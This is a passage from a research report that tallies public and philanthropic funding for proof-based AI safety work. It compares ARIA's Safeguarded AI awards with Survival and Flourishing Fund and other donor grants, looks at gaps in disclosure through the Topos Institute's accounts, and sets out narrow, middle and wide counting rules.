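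By June 2026, ARIA had visibly agreed to pay £43.2 million, but recipients may receive less because the programme's director can stop projects at quarterly reviews. Every amendment to a research agreement in these lists adds money. If ARIA ended a project early or reduced its budget, the original award would remain in the older document, and the total from the lists would still include it in full.

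The awards are not fully comparable because the July to September 2024 list excludes VAT, whereas later lists of new awards include it where it applies. The change probably has little effect on the first row of the table, because those programme awards were all grants, which usually carry no VAT. It could matter more for the later contracts. Contracts and their listed increases account for £27.6 million of the £43.2 million. If all of them included VAT at the standard 20%, about £4.6 million would be tax. ARIA is not registered for VAT, so the expenses in its accounts also include the tax.

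The figure with VAT is the right measure of what the government paid, but it may be too high for estimating how many researchers the money can employ. The lists do not show the tax on each contract, so £4.6 million is an upper limit, and the real amount could be much lower.

The lists also contain ordinary mistakes. In the April to June 2026 list, ARIA printed a medical award to Oxford as "£4,421,2940", which could mean £4.4 million or £44 million. The Safeguarded AI entries include the duplicate grant and a value with a missing comma. These errors are small, but they are a reason to check large entries against later amendments or the recipient's records.

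The largest problem may come in the 2026–27 accounts. ARIA was still labelling seed awards "Mathematics for Safe AI" in June 2026, but it has since moved Safeguarded AI to the Trust Everything, Everywhere opportunity space, where research spending was only £322,000 in 2025–26. If ARIA applies the new grouping to the 2026–27 accounts, spending on Mathematics for Safe AI could appear to fall sharply while spending on Trust Everything, Everywhere grows by tens of millions of pounds, even if the research itself has not changed.

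The previous year's column should show whether ARIA has combined the two spaces. If the 2025–26 figure for Trust Everything, Everywhere is revised to about £14.9 million, it has. There would then be no separate audited figures for this research after March 2026. Readers could still identify new awards from the quarterly lists if ARIA kept naming the programmes, but they could not use the lists to split the spending.

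## Grants that foundations and donors have published

Between 2022 and early December 2026, foundations and donors published about $6.5 million in grants for proof-based AI safety or for organisations that work on it. Another $0.5 million depends on the recipients raising money elsewhere. About three-quarters of the $6.5 million came from one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. About a tenth paid for specific projects, and the rest was general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work. The true total could be higher, because donors' records have more gaps than ARIA's, or lower, because some of the general support paid for unrelated work.

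### Grants with a stated purpose

Very few published grants list proofs or guarantees as their purpose. The best record to search is the full list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for Tallinn and a few other donors. The list gives the donor, recipient, amount and a one-line purpose for each grant. Two entries for 2026 clearly qualify. One supports a Stanford project called Lean Verification for Safe AI, named after Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The other supports research on the foundations of formal verification led by James Payor.

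Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing* describes a $100,000 grant to a non-profit "investigating the potential of formal specifications for steering future AI models". Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advised it on the grant. *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant data, lists a $30,000 grant from Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects.

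| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | Good Ventures | Atlas Computing | $100,000 | Exploring technical AI safety topics and developing proposals |
| 2026 | Tallinn | Stanford University | $35,000, plus a $40,000 matching pledge | Lean Verification for Safe AI |
| 2026 | Moskovitz ($198,000) and Tallinn ($9,000) | James Payor | $207,000 | Formal Verification Foundations Research |
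| 2026 | Manifund | Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars | $30,000 | Seminars on formal methods and verification, and a community website |

These grants come to $372,000, excluding the matching pledge. None of the records gives a grant's length, so the $207,000 for Payor's research could cover one year or three. The Manifund amount is the least certain, because it comes from a compilation and could be what the organisers asked for rather than what they received.

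Searching SFF's list for words such as "proof" and "verification" would produce a much longer table, but many of the entries would not belong in it. A project called Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs received $170,000 in 2022, but it appears to be about proving that AI cannot be made safe. In 2026, SFF listed $598,000 for the company TamperSec's hardware security work for "AI verification", which probably means checking what other people's chips are doing. Vanderbilt University received $5,000 for formal epistemology, a branch of philosophy.

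The word "guarantee" causes a bigger problem, because in 2024 SFF ran a $4.1 million round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would enforce rules on how people use AI chips. Including that round would raise the $6.5 million total by 63%. The table excludes it because its stated purpose is hardware, although some designs might use proofs.

A grant's stated purpose can also be too vague to qualify. SFF's 2025 entry for Payor reads only "research led by James Payor", so it does not qualify, even if the work was much the same as in 2026. The listing for a 2022 grant of $309,000 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison does not name a research group.

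### General support

Three organisations that received general support probably spent some of it on this field. Atlas Computing works on formal specifications and tools for writing them. The Topos Institute, which ARIA also funds, develops mathematical methods for modelling complex systems. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli non-profit with broader interests.

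All but one of the grants below are listed in SFF's records. The other, a contribution from Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science philanthropy, is listed in Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, an online ledger of that non-profit's income and spending.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Matching pledge | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $397,000 | – | General support |
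| 2022, first half | Tallinn | ALTER | $400,000 | – | General support |
| 2022, second half | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $653,000 | – | General support |
| 2023, first half | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $69,000 | – | General support |
| 2023, second half | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $70,000 | – | General support |
| 2023, second half | Tallinn | ALTER | $339,900 | – | General support |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $213,000 | – | General support |
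| 2024 | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $100,000 | – | General support |
| 2024 | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $300,000 | – | CatColab development |
| 2025 | Tallinn | Topos Institute | $200,000 | $20,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Tallinn | ALTER | $60,000 | $22,000 | General support |
| From February 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Atlas Computing | $300,000 | – | None given |
| 2026 | Moskovitz ($219,000) and Tallinn ($6,000) | Topos Institute | $225,000 | $418,000 | General support |
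| 2026 | Tallinn ($2,049,000) and Moskovitz ($727,000) | Atlas Computing | $2,776,000 | – | General support |

The totals below include the CatColab grant as project funding because CatColab is Topos's software for building formal models collaboratively. They include the Schmidt Sciences money as general support because the ledger lists no purpose for it.

| Year | Project grants | General support | Total | Matching pledges |
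|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0 | $1,450,000 | $1,450,000 | $0 |
| 2023 | $0 | $478,900 | $478,900 | $0 |
| 2024 | $300,000 | $313,000 | $613,000 | $0 |
| 2025 | $0 | $560,000 | $560,000 | $42,000 |
| 2026 | $272,000 | $3,001,000 | $3,273,000 | $458,000 |
| Before November 2025, year uncertain | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total | $672,000 | $5,802,900 | $6,474,900 | $500,000 |

The same grants divide by donor as follows, again without matching pledges:

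| Donor | Project grants | General support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | $344,000 | $4,556,900 | $4,900,900 |
| Moskovitz, through SFF | $198,000 | $946,000 | $1,144,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Good Ventures | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Manifund | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Total | $672,000 | $5,802,900 | $6,474,900 |

How much of the general support belongs in the total depends on the recipient. Most of Atlas's money probably does, given how Good Ventures describes Atlas's work. The case is weaker for Topos, whose mathematics has many other uses, and for ALTER. Without the general support for these two groups, the total would be about $3.7 million. The real figure is probably between $3.7 million and $6.5 million, if the records contain all the relevant grants.

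The SFF list for 2026 includes $2,975,000 for Oath Technologies, slightly more than Atlas received. Both grants go through Convergent Research, a charity that helps to launch new research organisations. The list doesn't say what Oath does. If Oath works on verified software, the total would rise to about $9.4 million, and this grant would add more to it than all the project grants combined.

Half of the $6.5 million dates from 2026, mostly from the single grant to Atlas. Funding had not grown steadily before then. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the two rounds in 2022 distributed about $18.1 million, of which Topos and ALTER received 8%. By 2025, as Tallinn gave more, the annual round had grown to $34.3 million, but the two organisations' share had fallen below 1%, even with matching pledges included.

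Published donations to Topos also give limited evidence on whether ARIA displaced private donors. They fell from $1.05 million in 2022 to $139,000 in 2023, before Safeguarded AI had made any awards, so ARIA's grants cannot explain that drop. Donations rose to $613,000 in 2024, when ARIA's first awards began, then fell to $200,000 in 2025. The second fall could reflect ARIA displacing donors, a change in the people evaluating applications, or the end of the CatColab grant, and data from one organisation is not enough to tell which.

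ARIA is now a larger source of funding for Topos than published donations. By June 2026, it had signed agreements worth about £4.4 million with the institute and its British sister organisation, while published donations to the institute totalled $2.2 million over five years.

### How SFF arrives at its amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists recommended grants, and readers often need a second document to work out what a recipient was due to receive. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the method. SFF recruits recommenders, who estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Suppose a recommender thinks the first $100,000 for a laboratory would do twice as much good per dollar as a gift to another charity, and any further money would do half as much good per dollar as that gift. With $150,000 to allocate, the recommender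 would give the laboratory $100,000 and the other charity $50,000.

Software combines the evaluators' estimates into a table of recommended grants. The donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. SFF says the method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

In 2024 and 2025, SFF divided the evaluators into a main panel of six and two panels of three, one on fairness and one on freedom. It also added a simulated evaluator based on the average of everyone's estimates. The amount recommended for each recipient was the sum of the four results. For Topos in 2025, the main panel contributed $7,000, the freedom panel $211,000, the fairness panel nothing and the simulated evaluator $2,000. The freedom panel also accounted for all $82,000 recommended for ALTER.

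The pattern was the same a year earlier. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all of Topos's $213,000 came from the freedom panel. Two of the panel's three members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years. Donor support for these organisations therefore depended on very few people, and a change of evaluators could end much of it.

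The actual payment can be very different from the recommendation. SFF makes some "speculation grants" before a round finishes, and the recipient keeps whichever is larger:

payment = the larger of the recommendation and the speculation grant

In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $4,000 for Topos, which had already been awarded a speculation grant of $70,000 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the same round, SFF recommended $223,000 for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology group led by Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI. Tallinn had separately given the group $1 million, which replaced the recommendation. The full list shows only the recommended amounts of $4,000 and $223,000. The table of grants leaves out the money for Tegmark's group because it was general support for a group that also does other kinds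 of AI research.

SFF's full list is inconsistent about which figure it shows when a speculation grant was larger than the recommendation. For 2024, it shows the $480,000 speculation grant to a laboratory at the Australian National University, not the $32,000 recommendation. For 2025, it goes back to showing the recommendation, even where the speculation grant was larger. Readers therefore have to check each round's announcement.

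ALTER's 2023 grant came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that ran at the same time and in which Tallinn was the largest funder. ALTER was to receive $339,900 in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000, but SFF's full list contains only the second. For Topos and ALTER together, the full list gives $96,000 in 2023, while the announcements give $478,900, about five times as much.

Since 2025, SFF has also offered matching pledges, which the donor pays only if the recipient raises money from others by a deadline:

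payment = the smaller of the pledge and (matching rate × outside donations)

At a matching rate of one, or dollar for dollar, Topos needed $20,000 from other donors by 30 September 2026 to receive its full $20,000 pledge. ALTER needed $22,000 by 31 March. Both deadlines have passed, but the full list does not show whether either organisation met its target. Matching matters more in 2026, when $418,000 of the $643,000 listed for Topos is marked the same way as the earlier pledges. Without new donors, Topos can count on only about a third of the $643,000.

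The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warns that Tallinn may not complete a grant, even one it recommended unconditionally, if the paperwork proves too difficult or slow. SFF expected to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, so some recipients may not have been paid by early December. The 2026 figures are best compared with ARIA's newly signed awards, though they are less certain to be paid.

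Some grants bypass the rounds. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes a small group, including Tallinn and a few anonymous voters, that approaches organisations itself and does not take applications. The group made the two 2024 grants to Topos, worth $100,000 and $300,000. Both grants appear on the committee's page and in the full list, so adding the totals from the two pages would count $400,000 twice.

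SFF's list seems to omit at least one contribution. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) thanked SFF for helping to fund a report on AI tools for formal methods, but neither the full list nor the 2024 announcement includes a grant to Atlas before 2026. The money may have come through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor can recommend gifts to charities. A donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Bank is Atlas's largest recorded source and has given $805,000 since April 2024. If all of that money came from an SFF donor, the 2024 total would more than double, but the ledger does not name the donor.

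### What other funders' records cover

Coefficient Giving has a separate page for each grant, with an amount, a date, a focus area and usually a paragraph on the purpose. The descriptions are better than SFF's, but the categories can mislead. Good Ventures' page on the Atlas grant lists it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search restricted to technical AI safety would miss it. The table's entry comes from a search for Atlas by name, not a review of Coefficient's whole database. It shows that Coefficient has supported this work at least once, but Coefficient may have made other grants for it.

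Moskovitz's role also makes it harder to total grants by funder. He gave $1,144,000 through SFF and, with Tuna, funds Good Ventures. Together these sources account for 19% of the $6.5 million. The grants that Coefficient recommended total only $100,000, so counting them alone would leave out most of his giving to the field.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes many small grants, often to individual researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in *April 2023*, reported 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023. The fund had recommended $13.0 million and paid $12.16 million, and the amount paid averaged about $37,000 per grant. A grant to a single researcher working on proofs could easily be one entry among hundreds.

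Another 52 of the fund's grantees asked it not to publish individual reports. Their grants were worth $1.41 million, about 12% of the money the fund paid. It is very unlikely that all of this went to formal methods, but if it had, the table's total for 2022 and 2023 would be 73% higher.

The AI Safety Fund, which combines money from AI companies and philanthropists, has grant records that are easier to search. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the recipients and project titles of 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total.

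None of the titles mentions proofs or formal verification, but the search covers only that group, so the fund's earlier grants could include such a project. The fund's donors include Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, so part of any grant it made would also be their money.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, appears in SFF's list as a donor. It contributed to four organisations in the second half of 2023 and gave $1 million to the hardware round in 2024. None of these grants was for proofs about AI systems. SFF's list doesn't include the institute's direct grants, so the institute may have funded the field that way. The list also has no entry from 2022 to 2026 for the Beneficial AI Foundation, another likely recipient.

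### When one donation appears twice

In the first half of 2021, SFF listed a $675,000 grant from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, confirms that the fund received it and reports $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients. Adding the two amounts gives $1,657,469. If the fund spent all of Tallinn's money on those 18 grants, this total counts his $675,000 twice and is 69% higher than the $982,469 the recipients received.

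The exact overlap is unknown because the fund pools its donations and may have kept some of the $675,000 for later. To avoid counting money twice, a total can include either what original donors give or what final recipients receive. These two totals can differ for a single year because a fund may hold a donation for months.

The grant table mostly lists original donors and leaves out gifts to organisations that make their own grants. The exception is Manifund, which is listed as the donor for the seminar grant. Manifund received $90,000 through SFF in 2024, some of which could have helped pay for the seminars. The table does not count that money, so the seminar grant appears only once.

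Recipients also pay one another. Miyazono reported that Atlas had signed a contract with Topos in 2024 to build prototypes of formal-methods tools. A donation to Atlas could therefore become income for Topos, and adding up the two organisations' accounts would count it twice. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists Tallinn as a major donor and SFF and Atlas as sources of grants. These sources overlap, because much of the money from SFF was Tallinn's and some of Atlas's may have been too.

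Adding the income in Atlas's ledger to the grant table would also count some money twice. The ledger records almost $2.1 million since April 2024, including the $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences that is already in the table. It might also include the Good Ventures grant. The ledger doesn't name Good Ventures, but it lists $360,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds and could have passed the grant on.

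## Donations that cannot be seen, and what recipients' accounts reveal

The $805,000 that Atlas Computing received through a donor-advised fund is public, but the donor's name is not. Other gifts leave no public trace. A recipient's total income is often easier to find, and it sets an upper limit on how much private money could be missing from donors' published lists. For the Topos Institute, that limit is about $1.4 million over three years, roughly as much as donors reported giving in the same period.

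### How gifts drop out of the record

With a donor-advised fund, the organisation that manages the account is legally the giver. Cause IQ, which compiles data on American non-profits, lists a $50,000 grant to Topos from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation but doesn't show whose account it came from. The donor could be new to the field or could be someone whose other gifts are already in the public lists.

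Individuals who give directly do not have to publish anything. On its supporters page, Topos Institute thanks the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and two of its own board members, Wesley Phoa and Blake Borgeson, as major donors, but gives no amounts or dates.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also encourages such gifts. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) recommends grants for other donors to make, beyond those Tallinn would pay for. A donor who follows the advice can pay the organisation without telling SFF. Matching pledges also encourage gifts that outside donors need not publish.

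When a grant goes through a fiscal sponsor, the amount may be public but not the project it funds. Ashgro, an American sponsor, received three seed awards from ARIA between July and September 2025, worth £1,158,741 in total, and ARIA's list names only Ashgro. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records are more informative than ARIA's here, because they list the project and the charity that receives the money in separate columns. They show that the Fund's six grants through Ashgro in 2026 included one for AI Safety Camp.

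Some grants are missing because a list is out of date or covers only one funding route. SFF warns that its full list may not yet include its newest recommendations. A February 2026 copy of SFF's home page, held by Longterm Wiki, gives a total of $41 million for 2024. SFF expected its main round that year to distribute only $19.86 million, so the announcement of that round leaves out about half the total.

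A published grant may also be returned. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave Topos $30,000 for an event in August 2022. After FTX collapsed that November, Topos began returning the money and removed FTX's logo from its supporters page, according to Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022). Its accounts still listed the $30,000 refund as owed in September 2023, but it had paid it by September 2024. Relying on an old list of FTX grants would therefore slightly overstate philanthropic funding.

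### What charities have to disclose

US law requires most charities to let the public inspect their annual tax return, Form 990. The return gives total income and separates government grants from other contributions. It also includes Schedule B, a list of large contributors. A charity with broad enough support lists those who gave at least $5,000 or 2% of the year's contributions, whichever is greater.

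The tax authority sees contributors' names, but a public charity can remove them from the copy it publishes. The public Schedule B in Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990*, which covers the year to September 2024, lists nine amounts, from $38,128 to $619,317, with the names left blank. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must include their donors' names in theirs.

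Information missing from a recipient's accounts can sometimes be found in the giver's filings. Foundations list their grants in their tax returns, and public charities must name each US organisation to which they gave more than $5,000. Gifts from a person's own bank account are not listed in this way.

Small organisations disclose less. According to *Topos Institute*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of tax returns, a non-profit with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form. One with under $50,000 in revenue only has to confirm that it still exists. A group whose only income was a $30,000 grant might therefore publish no financial figures.

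UK charities must produce public accounts, but these normally give total donations without naming the donors. The main exceptions involve people close to the charity, such as its trustees. A non-profit company that is not a registered charity files its accounts at Companies House and, if it is small, can legally leave the profit and loss account out of the public version. Outsiders may then be unable to find even its total income.

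Topos Institute's *Legal information* gives a company number for Topos Research UK but no charity number. The British company's income is public anyway, because its American parent's audited accounts include a breakdown.

All these documents arrive late. Topos's auditors signed the accounts for the year to September 2025 on 28 May 2026. If the next set takes as long, donations to Topos since October 2025 will not appear in audited accounts until about May 2027.

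### Subtracting the money with a known source

The residual method starts with everything an organisation received and removes whatever has a known source:

unexplained income = total income − government funding − fees and investment income − published private grants

Topos is a good test because it has audited accounts and receives money from both ARIA and private donors. The first five amounts below come from Topos Institute's *FY25 Financial Statements*, which combine the American and British organisations. The two grants come from SFF's list.

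| Year to 30 September 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total income | $2,717,916 |
| Government grants and contracts | −$1,765,342 |
| Investment income | −$17,404 |
| Miscellaneous income | −$19,477 |
| Private grants and contributions | $915,693 |
| Tallinn's 2024 grant for general support | −$213,000 |
| Tallinn's 2024 grant for CatColab | −$300,000 |
| Unexplained | $402,693 |

Matching published grants to Topos's financial years is difficult because SFF gives only the year or half-year of a grant, while Topos's financial year ends in September. The two largest amounts on the blank Schedule B for 2023–24 add up to $978,620, which is within $2,000 of Topos's government income that year, so they are probably federal grants. No other entry is above $170,000, so Topos probably did not receive the $300,000 for CatColab, its modelling software, in that year, unless it came in parts from different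 accounts. The following year, Topos recorded $319,043 in private gifts restricted to particular uses, which would fit the CatColab grant well.

The $170,000 entry is exactly the sum of two other grants from Tallinn, $70,000 from late 2023 and $100,000 from 2024. This could be a coincidence, since both are round numbers, but it is the best available indication of when Topos received the two grants. The six smaller entries total $523,595. One, for $50,000, could be the grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The others match none of the published grants to Topos.

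Grant dates matter less in a total covering several years, because a grant that moves from one year to the next stays in the total. The table below adds figures from Topos Institute's *FY24 Financial Statements*, which also cover the previous year.

| Year to 30 September | Private income | Published grants | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,076,635 | $722,000 | $354,635 |
| 2024 | $795,474 | $170,000 | $625,474 |
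| 2025 | $915,693 | $513,000 | $402,693 |
| Total | $2,787,802 | $1,405,000 | $1,382,802 |

Two of Tallinn's grants fall near the start and end of the period, so the unexplained total depends on when Topos recorded them. If it recorded his $653,000 grant from the second half of 2022 before October 2022, the total would rise to about $2.0 million. If it recorded his $200,000 grant for 2025 by the end of September 2025, the total would fall to about $1.2 million.

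### Why the remainder is only an upper limit

Hidden donations for AI safety could be far below $1.4 million, because that remainder includes any private income that did not match a published grant. Topos's supporters page also lists companies such as Chevron and Quantinuum. A company may pay for research it wants, and Topos could reasonably record the payment as a private grant. Topos does report some fees separately, and in 2021 these came to $239,000, a quarter of its revenue.

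The remainder may also include payments from Atlas Computing under its 2024 contract with Topos, which would not be new donations.

Some of the remainder probably had nothing to do with AI safety. In 2023–24 Topos also published a free mathematics textbook, helped run conferences and put lectures online. One of the blank entries could be a gift from someone who liked the textbook.

The figure is a reliable upper limit only if Topos received the published grants in those three years. Subtracting a grant that Topos received earlier, or never received, makes the figure too low. The full $2.8 million of private income is the only limit that doesn't depend on this assumption, but it is less useful because it includes the donations already known.

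Subtracting ARIA's awards instead of the income Topos recorded would cause a much larger error. On 4 September 2025, less than four weeks before the end of Topos's financial year, ARIA signed contracts worth £2,579,893 with the two Topos organisations. That is about $3.4 million at $1.30 to the pound, more than Topos's entire income for the year, so unexplained income would be negative even before subtracting donations. Topos records income from such contracts as it does the work, so almost all of this money belongs to later years.

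Tax adds a smaller difference. Without 20% VAT, the British contract would be worth £1,199,470. Adding the American contract gives £2,339,999, £1 short of a round £2.34 million. ARIA's figure for the British contract therefore probably includes £239,894 of VAT, which Topos would not count as income.

Adding up the two organisations' separate accounts would also count the same money twice. The American organisation gave its British subsidiary $96,125 in 2024–25. The auditors removed this transfer from the combined total, leaving about $75,000 that the British company received from other private sources. No published grant to Topos lists the British company as the recipient.

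### How much of Topos's income came from each side

The accounts also give a different picture of Topos's dependence on ARIA. In 2024–25, Topos's income probably came in nearly equal thirds from the US government, ARIA and private sources. US federal agencies provided about $924,000 (34%), and private sources provided $915,693. The rest of its government income, about $841,000, came from other governments. Almost all of this was probably from ARIA, since nearly all of Topos's government income in the previous two years was from US federal agencies, and British agencies owed Topos money at the end of 2024–25.

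By contrast, ARIA's awards to Topos by June 2026 were worth about two and a half times the donations published since 2022. Both comparisons are accurate, but some of the award money is for work that Topos will do in 2026 and 2027. ARIA's share of Topos's income has probably grown since September 2025.

The accounts also weaken the case that ARIA displaced Topos's private donors. Published donations fell by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, but private income rose by 15% in the year to September 2025, the first in which ARIA's money was important. Part of that rise came from grants that donors agreed in 2024, so the next accounts will be a better test.

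### Where the method does not work

Several other organisations receive money from both ARIA and the donors in SFF's list, but few are as easy to examine as Topos. The ARIA amounts below are from its lists for July to September 2025 and January to March 2026. The SFF amounts are for 2026 and exclude matching pledges.

| Recipient | ARIA | Donors through SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus Research | £186,017 | $513,000 |
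| Ashgro | £1,158,741 | $641,000 |
| Convergent Research | £23,100,000 | $5,751,000 |

Timaeus is a separate non-profit, so its tax return should eventually allow the same calculation. Ashgro's return would combine the income of every project it sponsors, so an unexplained $500,000 could belong to any of them.

Convergent Research's funding is even harder to interpret. Its SFF money is for Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies. Its ARIA money comes from two grants for "focused research organisations", which ARIA lists separately from Safeguarded AI without saying what the organisations will study. The two grants total more than half the value of all the Safeguarded AI agreements in ARIA's lists, so including them by mistake would badly distort a comparison. Universities pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a hidden gift to one laboratory would be a tiny part of the university's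 income.

Recipients' announcements can help, but often leave out the necessary detail. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI said it had obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. It named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund as principal funders. It gave no amount for any funder or project.

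SFF's contribution is the easiest to check. Its 2025 list includes $200,000 for FAR.AI and a matching pledge of up to $719,000, together at most about 3% of the $30 million. The rest came from the other four funders and perhaps from others that FAR.AI did not name.

FAR.AI plans to spend the $30 million on research into robustness and deception, a governance team, fellowships and events. It also mentions "formal safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe and may or may not include proofs. Spending 1% of the money on formal methods would add $300,000 to philanthropic funding for the field, while spending 10% would add $3 million, almost half of the $6.5 million that donors have published. The announcement doesn't give enough detail to choose between these figures, so the total should exclude the $30 million.

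### Why missing gifts make ARIA look larger

ARIA must publish its awards above £25,000. It removes individuals' names but keeps the amounts, so a person who received a £299,760 seed award in August 2025 is listed only as an "Individual Creator". A private donor can give the same amount without publishing a name or a figure. Gaps in the records therefore mostly lower the recorded philanthropic total. If donors gave twice as much as they published, a comparison based on the published figures would overstate ARIA's funding relative to theirs by a factor of two.

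Other errors could offset some of the effect of hidden gifts, but there is no reason to expect them to offset all of it. The published philanthropic total includes general support that may have paid for unrelated work, and ARIA does not list smaller increases to its agreements.

Missing gifts also affect comparisons between donors. Tallinn accounts for about three-quarters of the published money, partly because SFF publishes his grants. None of it came from McCaleb, Phoa or Borgeson, although Topos considers all three major donors.

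## Deciding which grants count

Even a complete list of donations would not show which ones belong in the comparison. LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, had raised over $35 million by August 2025. That is more than five times the $6.5 million in published grants found so far, and one could reasonably count all of it or none of it. A total is useful only if another person working from the same records would include the same grants.

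### The three tests

| Count | What the grant must pay for | A water-tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A proof, or a numerical limit on a probability, about what an AI system does, or mathematics designed for such proofs | Proving that a neural network running the pump never lets the tank overflow |
| Middle | Also proofs about ordinary software or hardware, and tools for writing and checking proofs, if the funder or recipient gives harm from AI as a reason | Proving that the pump's software ignores intruders, because AI is helping more people to break in |
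| Wide | Also AI for mathematics, proof software built for any reason, mathematical theories of how AI systems learn or behave, and research on how institutions would use proofs | Improving a general proof checker that both of the other projects use |

A grant that meets the test for one count is also included in every wider count. The evidence must describe the funded work, so a recipient's reputation is not enough. If a grant covers several kinds of work and nobody has published how the money was divided, the whole sum goes into the narrowest count that covers all of them. A grant described only by the name of a programme in this field goes into the wide count.

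The rule for mixed grants makes the narrow totals low. But the alternative is to guess how to split each grant, and two people would rarely guess the same split.

### Sorting ARIA's awards

The theory awards, worth £5.3 million, pass the narrow test because ARIA intended them to help people check that a controller meets its specification. According to Ammann's list of funded projects, ARIA asked the teams to define languages for world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates.

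The brief is better evidence than the project titles for deciding which grants count, since a title may describe only the technique a team is using. The titles suggest a broader field. Only 8 of the 22 mention AI, machine learning or neural networks, and one project is called Unified Automated Reasoning for Randomised Distributed Systems. Ammann also hopes the theory will become a general foundation for representing knowledge, comparable to the 1970 relational model behind most databases. Sorting by title would remove 14 projects from the narrow count.

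One of the 22 is Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, led by Vanessa Kosoy at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that Tallinn also supports. Learning theory studies what a system can work out from data and how many mistakes it makes in the process. Its theorems often limit those mistakes, which is a kind of guarantee, but a theorem about idealised learners does not certify any particular AI system. The narrow count includes the award because Kosoy's team had the same brief as the others. Including it barely affects ARIA's total, since the average theory award was about £250,000, but donors' grants for similar theory should be treated the same way.

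The infrastructure and interface contracts, worth £14.6 million, are harder to classify. The teams are building something like a shared database for programs, specifications and proofs, which can reject changes that lack a valid proof, and ways for people to audit what AI agents put into it. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple widened the purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and handling more informal knowledge. These are therefore general tools and belong in the middle count. But ARIA signed the contracts before it announced the wider purpose, so there is also a case for the narrow count. Counting them there would more than double ARIA's narrow total.

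ARIA does not label its sociotechnical awards, but they are probably the six agreements it signed between April and June 2025, excluding Hash's letter of intent. These total £3.39 million, almost exactly the £3.4 million on offer. The work covers how groups should agree on acceptable risks, how one organisation can trust another's proof, and who should govern the technology afterwards. It matters because a proof does not protect anyone if the specification is wrong. But most of these projects will not produce proofs or proof software, so they belong in the wide count. Research on checking a proof without seeing the private data behind it could qualify for the middle count if ARIA published its cost separately.

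Donors' grants for AI governance likewise count only if they concern the use of proofs. All three counts therefore exclude the $4.1 million hardware round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), except for any project whose description mentions proofs.

Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks develop during training, has a six-month grant of £186,017. Its research is mathematical and concerns AI systems directly, which is a reason to include it in the narrow count. However, ARIA describes the grant only as "Research and Development" under Safeguarded AI, so this report includes it only in the wide count. The grant makes up 0.4% of the programme's agreements, so the choice makes little difference.

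| ARIA's agreements to June 2026 | Amount | Enters at |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, including ALTER | £5.3m | Narrow |
| Application pilots | £4.8m | Narrow |
| Grants to prepare machine-learning proposals | £0.2m | Narrow |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.6m | Middle |
| Increases to earlier agreements, except Galois | £10.1m | Middle |
| Sociotechnical research | £3.4m | Wide |
| Timaeus | £0.2m | Wide |
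| Six awards that match no particular call | £1.5m | Wide |
| Increase for Galois | £3.2m | Wide |
| Seed awards | £4.6m | Wide |

The narrow total is £10.3 million, the middle total £35.0 million and the wide total £47.8 million. The pilots are in the narrow total because ARIA wanted them to lead to AI products with quantitative safety guarantees. The increases are in the middle total because some could be for either pilots or tooling.

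### Is verified software AI safety?

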